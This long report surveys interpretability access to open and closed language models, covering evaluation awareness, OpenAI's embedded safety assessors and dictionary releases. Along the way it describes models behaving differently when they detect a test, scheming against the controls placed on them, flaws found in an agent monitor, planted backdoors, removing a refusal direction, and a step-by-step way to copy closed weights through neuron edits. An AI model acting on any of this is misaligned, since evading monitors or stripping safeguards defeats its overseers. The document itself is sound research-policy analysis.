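Steering can also make open models write that they are being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model to label such remarks in the reasoning text, finds the corresponding direction with a probe, and steers models towards or away from it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering the Olmo3 and Qwen3 families towards "evaluation" increases the number of these remarks, though by very different amounts. Without steering, most of these models almost never mention a test, which leaves little to suppress and makes them poor subjects for repeating Anthropic's main experiment.

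Open models are better for studying when the signal develops. In the base models, steering worked best at scattered layers with no clear peak. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations, the effect was concentrated in fewer layers and stayed there through later training. Anthropic also found that signs of a test grew stronger during Claude's training, but outsiders can't run new tests on Claude's intermediate versions.

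### Does awareness grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes separate tests from ordinary use better in larger models. Across four model families, the improvement follows a power law, so multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor multiplies the signal by another fixed factor. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also finds that steering a 32-billion-parameter model increases awareness two to three times as much.

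Extending this trend to Claude or GPT would be risky. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it cannot follow a power law indefinitely. If a probe scored 0.70 and each tenfold increase in size multiplied the score by 1.26, the next two scores would be 0.88 and an impossible 1.11. Larger models may also be easier to probe in general, since probes for true and false statements improve with size too. To show that awareness in particular grows, a study would have to compare it with unrelated concepts in the same models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outside researchers could not place them on the curve.

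The location of the signal is less predictable than its strength. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes probes on every layer of 11 models. The most informative depth shifted with size in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but Llama 3.2, with only two small models to compare, did not show the same pattern. A researcher therefore can't assume that the best layer in a small model will also be best in a larger one, let alone in Claude.

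### What carried over

The findings that carried over best between open and closed models were about which kinds of internal representations they contain. Both GPT-4o and the open models contain directions for malicious characters that can switch broad misalignment on, and directions for the helpful assistant that can switch it off. Claude and the open models both carry an internal signal of being tested that often doesn't show up in their output. Studying only the open models would have given a researcher roughly the right idea of what to look for in the closed ones.

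More specific predictions were less reliable. Results from the open models poorly predicted which latents could reverse misalignment, and they cast doubt on how quickly good training repairs it. The disagreement over evaluation awareness is more serious for safety work. A researcher who relied on the HarmBench result might have expected Claude to behave better without signs of a test, but in Anthropic's experiments it sometimes behaved worse.

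These two effects are also a favourable sample, because developers had already described them publicly and both appear in small models. Emergent misalignment is especially easy to reproduce, because researchers cause it with a dataset that anyone can copy. Faults that come from a developer's own training data are much harder to reproduce. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led them to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Without those examples, outside researchers would have had no reason to expect the same fault in an open model.

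## Outside researchers inside closed developers: OpenAI's assessors of November 2026

Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's Russian answers to faulty training examples because they had the model, its activations and its training data. Outsiders can investigate a closed model this way only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

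METR is a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and how well developers control them. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, also a non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire is the interpretability company that made dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1. None of them is a university, and only Goodfire has the job of analysing the models' internals.

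### From a week of testing to a desk on site

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before release and had to finish within days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on two early versions of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

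These tests could still be broad. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, for GPT-5, outside laboratories used their own methods to study deception, cyber attacks and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI gave them access to early checkpoints.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and here Apollo Research cites its earlier case for deeper white-box access. The paper argues that final tests could not have caught the fault behind the July attack on Hugging Face because the fault arose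 much earlier in development.

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued to them stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

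The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was shorter still. The magazine Mother Jones reports that three researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The idea came from Anthropic, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* describes OpenAI as apparently the first to act on it. So far, OpenAI's pilots can be compared only with Anthropic's promise.

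### What each assessor may see and publish

The four agreements differ in subject, depth and openness.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access to models | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, with raw chains of thought | a report after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | queries to selected models and checkpoints | two reports after redactions |
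| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | samples from checkpoints of that run | findings after redactions |
| Goodfire | the causes of unwanted behaviour during training | analysis of internals | findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, examining how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. They may use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and they may read raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI will also provide selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents that set out its safety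 arguments.

OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It keeps editorial control of the report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, including results on internal-only models.

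Apollo Research will have more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI will supply relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement-learning runs for this work, including rewards and the available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or for reasons of security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo Research can suggest candidates.

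Apollo Research may publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect them.

METR has more freedom but a narrower subject. Under OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it goes, but only for one very large training run. According to a footnote, METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

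### Who gets to read the activations

"Access to checkpoints" may be only black-box access. An assessor who can only query a checkpoint cannot inspect its internal computation, even if the checkpoint is unreleased and the replies include the raw reasoning.

The published terms for Apollo Research and METR describe querying and sampling. Transluce's terms add raw chains of thought, which are also text. OpenAI mentions source code and training data among the resources it may share, so the assessors will see much that no academic has seen. Source code shows how the model computes in general, but not what it has learned. The assessors would need activations to find a direction for test awareness or a toxic persona.

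This matters most for Apollo Research's question of whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could often decode DeepSeek R1's final answer from its activations long before the answer appeared in the reasoning text. If a plan to subvert controls were also present in the activations before it appeared in the text, someone reading the transcript might find it late or not at all. Apollo Research could look for actions that don't fit a model's stated reasoning, but a probe would be a more direct test if the team had examples of subversion to train it on.

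Goodfire will do the interpretability work, embedding its own researchers and using its platform to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This requires at least read access to activations, and testing causes would normally require write access too. Nobody has said that Goodfire or any other assessor will take away a copy of the weights, and under OpenAI's protocols the work takes place in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

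Goodfire, the assessor with the deepest access to internals, is therefore doing the work least like an independent assessment. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi, whose post also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but outsiders will learn about GPT's internals from Goodfire only what it and OpenAI decide to publish.

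### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an assessor has missed.

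Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI gave them reasons to be harsh, but they also knew the earlier arrangements firsthand.

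Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published agreements support most of its criticism, since OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, selects Apollo Research's interviewees and narrowed METR's proposal.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.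 The pilots may well satisfy the accord, but they don't give anyone the access that Altman described in September.

The critics mostly ask for access, such as Slack messages and unrestricted interviews, that would help an assessor find out whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This would do little to help an interpretability researcher find out whether GPT represents deception in the same way as an open model. An employee who studies the model's internals has access to those internals as well as to Slack and colleagues, so "employee-like access" leaves unclear which kind of employee the company has in mind.

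### Ways to compare levels of access

Before the pilots, Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) had examined what kinds of access different research projects need. Structured access means that a developer keeps the weights but lets outsiders interact with the model under controlled conditions. Commercial interfaces offer this only in a very limited form, and the paper recommended interfaces designed for research.

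In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued against relying on outputs alone. An auditor with black-box access who wants to find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards has to try many wordings and see which ones work. With access to gradients, the auditor can see which changes to the input would most increase the chance of a harmful answer and use that to guide the search. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also check whether a capability that seems absent returns after a little training.

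The same paper distinguishes white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Apollo Research will get a good deal of outside-the-box information about selected models but, under the published terms, can only query the models themselves.

A scale proposed in January 2026 combines access to a model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 is partial or "grey-box" access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. AL3 probably allows the most accurate assessments of risk. It might suit a model that is a large step beyond its predecessors, or one whose release depends on the assessment.

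By this standard, Apollo Research comes closest to AL2. Goodfire has the model access of AL3, but OpenAI has not described the accompanying information in enough detail to place Goodfire there with confidence. The levels also don't reflect how long each assessor has access. Apollo Research will have four months and Transluce six weeks, though even six weeks is several times as long as most earlier tests.

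GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 and co-written by Casper, offers a more practical standard. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Its three priorities are how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots are temporary and concentrate on alignment, and METR's further work on monitoring is not yet settled. Transluce does have a way to escalate complaints, first to its contact at OpenAI and then to the company's executives and the board's safety committee.

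European rules give outside evaluators some support but do not entitle a university to a model's internals. Developers sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, and for "appropriate access", but does not specify what that means in practice. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards, which would help a university group study the models' behaviour.

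The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. An academic could be one of those experts, but would work on the Commission's questions. EU law has a broader precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks to society. No equivalent duty covers the activations of a language model.

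### Could a developer offer remote experiments to universities?

Closed developers already give academics free credits for black-box access through their ordinary interfaces. None appears to offer universities a standing programme for experiments on model internals. A developer could set one up with software like NDIF's, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested. Researchers could then work remotely, which would avoid the staff time needed to escort visitors. Going by the summer pilot, if a hundred academic projects each sent one visitor for six weeks, and each visitor needed an escort, escorting them would take up the working year of about twelve employees.

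They would create a different problem, because a researcher with unrestricted read and write access can copy the weights. Suppose a researcher sets the input of a weight matrix *W* to the vector **e**ᵢ, which has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The output is then

$$W\mathbf{e}_i = \text{column } i \text{ of } W$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the last matrix of each MLP has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. A researcher could run a prompt of 14,336 tokens and switch on a different neuron at each token, and the outputs would contain the whole matrix. The matrix's roughly 59 million weights take up 117 megabytes at 16-bit precision and would download in two seconds at 60 megabytes per second. This is harmless when the weights are public, but on a closed model, the same kind of edit that turned "truth" into "lie" could be used to steal the weights.

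A limit on the size of results would make it much harder to copy a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Downloading it would take about nine hours at 60 megabytes per second, but more than 5,000 years at one megabyte a day. A megabyte is enough for many experiments. For example, patching 80 layers at 15 token positions for 32 prompts produces 38,400 logit differences, which take up about 154 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. The developer would also have to stop people from pooling accounts, since a thousand accounts could download the model in between five and six years.

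The model's architecture is secret as well as its weights. To write an experiment, a researcher normally needs to know the names and shapes of the model's parts, which would reveal the number of layers and the width of the residual stream. The developer could let researchers refer to depth as a percentage and hide the rest. That would be enough for probing or steering, but anyone studying the attention mechanism would need to know how it works.

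Another danger is that researchers could switch off the safeguards. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is simple to compute, and a frontier model with it removed might help a user with a cyber attack when the public version would refuse. A developer could keep such outputs on the server and return only a score, or let only researchers it had vetted run the experiment.

With these restrictions, the service could offer a short menu of experiments instead of arbitrary code. One could test how test awareness affects safety, since open models and Claude seemed to give opposite results. A university group could send Anthropic a set of prompts that look like tests, a set that look like ordinary use, and the HarmBench requests. The server would compute a steering vector from the two sets, apply it to Claude, and return the attack success rate. It would repeat the procedure with random directions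 of the same length. The group would receive a few dozen numbers but no activations.

The same approach would allow a fair test of a closed developer's dictionary. The server could fit one probe to the latents and another to the raw activations, then return both accuracies on held-out text. Researchers would have to trust that the server ran the test as requested. To earn that trust, the developer could run the same software on an open-weight model, where outsiders can check the results on their own hardware. OpenAI could use gpt-oss for this, and Google could use Gemma.

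A menu would still exclude much exploratory work. In the "living room" example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a faulty latent because they could read the classifier's inputs one by one. A researcher who receives only an accuracy score cannot notice something odd in the underlying data. For exploratory work, a secure room with OpenAI-issued devices is better than a restricted remote service, and a university could send researchers to one if OpenAI agreed to admit them.

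### An assessor's report and a result others can repeat

CNA notes that companies worry that people who work inside them could carry secrets to competitors. OpenAI's protocols include secure workspaces, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its earlier list of principles for assessors, asked for time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a finding describes a way around a security system that is still in use. It is harder to justify for a finding about how a model represents its own identity, unless the finding also reveals how to attack the model.

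Each of these protections gives the developer more control over its assessors. An assessor who hopes for deeper access in the future has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer, and Transluce is already planning a follow-up in early 2027 on terms it has yet to agree with OpenAI. The safeguards against this pressure mostly consist of disclosure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will also document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research says its right to describe the limits of its work is essential. Readers will at least be able to tell when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see, which they could not do with the summary of the monitoring review that METR and Redwood published in October.

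Even a completely independent assessor would do a different job from a university researcher. Apollo Research starts from claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" and checks them for particular models over a particular period. That is the right way to judge whether OpenAI's safety arguments hold. A researcher studying how models come to represent subversion would want to follow unexpected results, compare several models, and drop the original question if a better one came up. METR's freedom to choose its own searches comes closest to this, but it applies only within one training run.

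The assessors' findings will also be difficult to reproduce. When Korznikov and colleagues questioned what sparse autoencoders learn, anyone could download Gemma 2 2B and repeat the test with a different random dictionary. When Rao and colleagues doubted that misaligned models could be repaired so quickly, they could rerun the experiment with training answers of matched length. To check Transluce's results in the same way, another group would need the same models and transcripts, and OpenAI would have to approve the group's staff.

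## How developers' choices of what to release shape academic research

OpenAI decides which models its embedded assessors may query and which employees they may interview. No one gives university groups such orders, but they can only examine models and dictionaries that someone has released. For Claude and GPT, academics must rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about the models' internals. Open-weight models give researchers more choice, and it is less obvious how far developers' releases shape research on them.

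### The dictionaries that stayed inside

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three dictionaries that Anthropic had trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Anthropic published the equations, much of the training recipe and pages of sampled passages on which latents discussed in the paper fire, but it did not release the dictionaries.

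Templeton and colleagues did not report Sonnet's size and left the units off some charts because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They don't separately explain why Anthropic did not release the dictionaries. One possible reason is that the files would reveal the width of the model's residual stream, since each direction in a residual-stream dictionary has that many entries. Without the files, outsiders had to guess the width. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, gives about 12,000 if Sonnet is built like GPT-3, and about 8,200 if it is closer to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. At those widths, the largest dictionary would have about 2,800 or 4,100 latents per dimension of the residual stream.

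The same post objects to the name of the paper's best-known latent, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the text it fires on is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, and that weaker ones include similar bridges and other monuments. Both statements can be true, but readers have only the published samples to judge the label by and can't run the latent on new text to see how often the label misleads.

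OpenAI released more the following month, when it described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). It published code for training autoencoders and displaying their latents, a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, and a viewer for browsing latents from both models. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement for withholding the GPT-4 dictionary.

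OpenAI reported that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Nobody outside the company can repeat this measurement or find out which abilities suffered. The technical paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), also introduces measures of latent quality, on which larger autoencoders generally did better. Outsiders can repeat that comparison on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

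Anthropic's missing dictionary files would have been of some use even without the models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two very small GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In the wider dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the narrower one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". This comparison requires only the two dictionary files. The study also found that the narrower dictionary reconstructed activations considerably worse wherever the "make sure" latent was active, but testing this required the model itself. With Anthropic's files, outsiders could have checked whether the dictionary of 34 million latents contained directions missing from the smaller ones, but not whether those directions mattered to how Claude works.

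In 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that even developers that publish weights do not always release their most advanced models.

### DeepMind's two lists of open problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, the same year its own dictionaries performed worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. In December, it nevertheless released a much larger suite of dictionaries than before. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change in priority and says the team hopes the dictionaries will still be useful to others. The two decisions are compatible because a team can stop trying to improve a tool and still release its best version.

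Both technical papers end with a list of problems that the team hopes outsiders will work on. Lieberum and colleagues listed 25 in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues listed 22 in 2025. Eighteen appear on both lists, some reworded.

| Group of problems | 2024 | 2025 | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | 4 | structure and relationships among latents | none |
| Practical uses | 4 | 7 | none | real-world failures such as hallucination; misleading correlations; auditing games |
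| Finding faults in SAEs | 5 | 4 | whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts; computable measures of interpretability | tasks that allow comparison with simple baselines |
| Circuits | 3 | 3 | none | none |
| Existing questions about models | 5 | 4 | features spread across attention heads | none |
| Improving SAEs | 3 | 0 | circular features; features spread across layers; lower-precision dictionaries | none |

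McDougall and colleagues write that the new list reflects both changes in their views and what the release is suited to. They are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical work such as debugging strange behaviour, and less excited about new SAE designs. The table supports most of this. The new list has no questions about improving SAEs and three more about practical uses. One addition is the auditing game, in which investigators might use a dictionary to find out whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal.

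The number of circuit questions did not change, however. The greater interest in circuits shows mainly in what Google built, including transcoders for every layer, and in how the team reworded a question. In 2024 it asked what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition. In 2025 it asked the same about Gemma 3 4B, and also whether the algorithm resembles the one Anthropic had found in Claude. An outside researcher who takes up the 2025 question is following the lead of both Google and Anthropic.

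Some of the dropped questions had become less pressing for Google. It had built crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders to handle features spread across layers. Lieberum and colleagues had found that running the dictionaries and the model at 16-bit precision made a negligible difference, although this does not show how much further one could compress a dictionary.

In 2024, the heading over the practical problems included a request for comparisons with "fair baselines". By 2025 the request was gone from the heading, but finding tasks for these comparisons had become a separate problem. The team had since learned that a dictionary can easily perform worse than a baseline.

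Academics kept working on the questions that Google dropped. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones, which bears directly on whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. Chanin's audit of SAEBench examined how reliable the field's measures are the same year. The list may have encouraged some projects without keeping researchers away from others.

### What is known about dependence

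Nobody appears to have counted which models and dictionaries interpretability papers used in 2025 and 2026, or checked whether their topics shifted after each release. The NDIF team's survey of 184 papers recorded only models and ends in 2024. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) shows that a far larger count is feasible. It uses 185,384 publications and a survey of 138 researchers to measure how interpretability work influences the wider study of language processing, but the publications date from 2018 to 2023, before the suites existed.

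Gemma 3 would be a good test of how releasing dictionaries affects research on a model, because most of its sizes were available for nine months before their dictionaries. Google released the Gemma 2 models and their dictionaries too close together for paper counts to separate their effects. Suppose 20 papers used Gemma 3 in the nine months before the dictionaries were released and 60 in the nine months after, while papers on a similar model without new dictionaries rose from 20 to 40. Growth in the field would then account for 20 of the 40 extra papers, and the dictionaries for at most the other 20.

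The evidence that releases shape research consists of individual choices rather than a count. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, chosen partly for their "prominence" in the field. By then, all but Qwen2.5 had public suites of dictionaries, and *MIB* describes Qwen2.5 as not yet extensively studied. Including a model because it is already prominent gives researchers another reason to study it, even though *MIB* warns that GPT-2 Small may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models.

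Replication also influences which models researchers study. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) had to use GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B because it repeats an earlier study of those models, and it adds Llama 3.1 8B. All three come ready to use in TransformerLens, a popular software library, which may have mattered more here than any developer's recent release. The same could be true of *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), which, like the first study, needed no dictionary of learned features. It used two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama 2 model, all at least two years old.

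Upload dates on Neuronpedia show roughly which models people build dictionaries for. The site's page for GPT-2 Small lists six releases between December 2023 and July 2024, then none until two in November 2026. The gap began just as the first Gemma Scope came out. The *Gemma-2-2B* page lists three more releases by other groups between April and October 2025, after Google had replaced that model with Gemma 3. This pattern would fit a developer's suite attracting further work to the same model, but the evidence is a small number of uploads to one website, and researchers had other good reasons to leave GPT-2.

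Google's choice of layers limited which layers *Many Are My Names* could study. Google's releases also affect which tools newcomers learn first. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, planned to replace the old Gemma Scope with the new one in its exercises. Students who complete the updated exercises could then start a project on Gemma 3 right away.

However, Neuronpedia also hosts dictionaries by individual researchers for models whose developers had not provided them. David Chanin trained some for Gemma 4, for which Google had apparently released none, and others for Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 7B. Andy Arditi contributed dictionaries for gpt-oss. These researchers still needed the developers to publish the models' weights.

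### The case against convenience, and the replies

Small savings of effort could narrow the range of models that researchers study. Downloading a dictionary takes minutes, while training one takes care and a day or more of computing, so a researcher with a deadline picks the model that already has dictionaries, labels and tutorials. The resulting paper makes that model the natural comparison for the next one. After several such papers, researchers could know Gemma 2 2B in detail but have hardly studied the internals of a trillion-parameter model. The same pressure applies to methods, since a study that uses free sparse autoencoders takes less time and computing than one that needs some other learned decomposition.

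This would be harmful only if researchers would do more informative work without the releases, which is doubtful for many of them. Participants in the European NDIF trial mostly used small models even when a large one was available. The suites also did not displace cheaper methods. Lieberum and colleagues point out that probes and steering vectors were already available to everyone, and that the cost of sparse autoencoders limited outside research. Without Google's dictionaries, a researcher working alone, such as Chopra, would probably have studied fine-tuning with probes or not at all.

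Researchers have also used the releases to produce much of the evidence against the technique, including the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and Delisle and Tan's criticism of reconstruction scores. A developer could have better protected its method from such criticism by publishing only a viewer.

Google seems to have learned from outsiders too. The first suite used only one random seed, as Paulo and Belrose had pointed out, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether another run would find the same latents. McDougall and colleagues released copies with different seeds for four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at one combination of width and sparsity. They don't attribute this change to the criticism, although it addresses the problem.

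They also gave a few dictionaries a short round of end-to-end fine-tuning. It penalises an autoencoder when its reconstruction changes the model's predictions, as well as when the reconstruction is inaccurate:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, KL measures how much the predictions change, and β is a weight the team chooses. Because α rescales the KL term to the size of the MSE term, β = 1 gives them equal weight. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in a 2024 paper, and Karvonen later refined it. Neuronpedia lists dictionaries from the 2024 work under GPT-2 Small, an old model that was convenient for experiments. A developer has since used the method in its release for a new model.

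A developer can't easily undo a release. Both Gemma Scope suites of dictionaries have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the files as long as they give credit. Google can't revoke the licence for copies that people already hold, so research on the existing dictionaries could continue even if Google stopped making new ones. However, most experiments also need the model, and Gemma 2 has a separate, custom licence.

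According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers this permanence dangerous when it applies to the models themselves. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights help security. Both sides have a commercial interest. Axios notes that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, worry that the largest companies will use safety rules to shut out competitors. If such rules reduced the number of open models, Anthropic and OpenAI would have shaped academic research more than they did by keeping two sets of dictionaries.

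### Paying for dictionaries with public money

A public programme could train dictionaries for the models researchers most want to study, using several random seeds for each, and publish them all with the training text. No public funder appears to run such a programme, although public grants have supported related tools such as NDIF and CLT-Forge.

The computing needed to train a dictionary for every layer of Kimi K3 would be affordable. At the rental prices used earlier, running the model over 8 billion tokens costs about $2,900, and training one dictionary on the resulting activations costs about $550. If each run supplied activations for about ten layers, K3's 93 layers would need ten runs and 93 dictionaries, for a total of about $80,000. At a quarter of the assumed efficiency, the total would be about $320,000, still within the size of an ordinary research grant. The estimate covers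 one residual-stream dictionary per layer, with no transcoders and no choice of sparsity, and it excludes the cost of engineers to keep K3 running.

Hundreds of sparse autoencoders might be the wrong thing for a public body to buy. DeepMind has turned away from basic work on them, and such a large order would tie academics to one technique more firmly than Google did. Paying for time on a running copy of K3 would help researchers who want to train sparse autoencoders as well as those who want to probe, patch or try something new. Buying sparse autoencoders would then make sense for a few layers that many groups agree to share.

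### Requiring developers to release a small relative

Public money cannot buy white-box access to Claude or GPT. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that governments require every developer of a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it, with a similar architecture and between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data, distil the large model into it, and publish its weights within one to three months of the large model's deployment. The size range is meant to obscure the original's size. For example, a 10-billion-parameter analog could belong to a model with between 200 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

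The proposal depends on findings from the small model carrying over to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a planted backdoor. A steering vector suppressed the backdoor, and a translated version of the vector did the same in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, cutting the trigger rate from about 100% to under 5%. In another study, Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models into an 8-billion-parameter one.

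These results are encouraging, but the larger models had only about three to eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 are a reason for caution. Those with 7 to 32 billion parameters fall within the proposed size range, but Boppana and colleagues got different probing results from them than from R1. DeepSeek built them on other companies' base models, so a true analog with the same data and architecture might match its larger model more closely. Only the developer could test this, because the test requires the closed model's activations.

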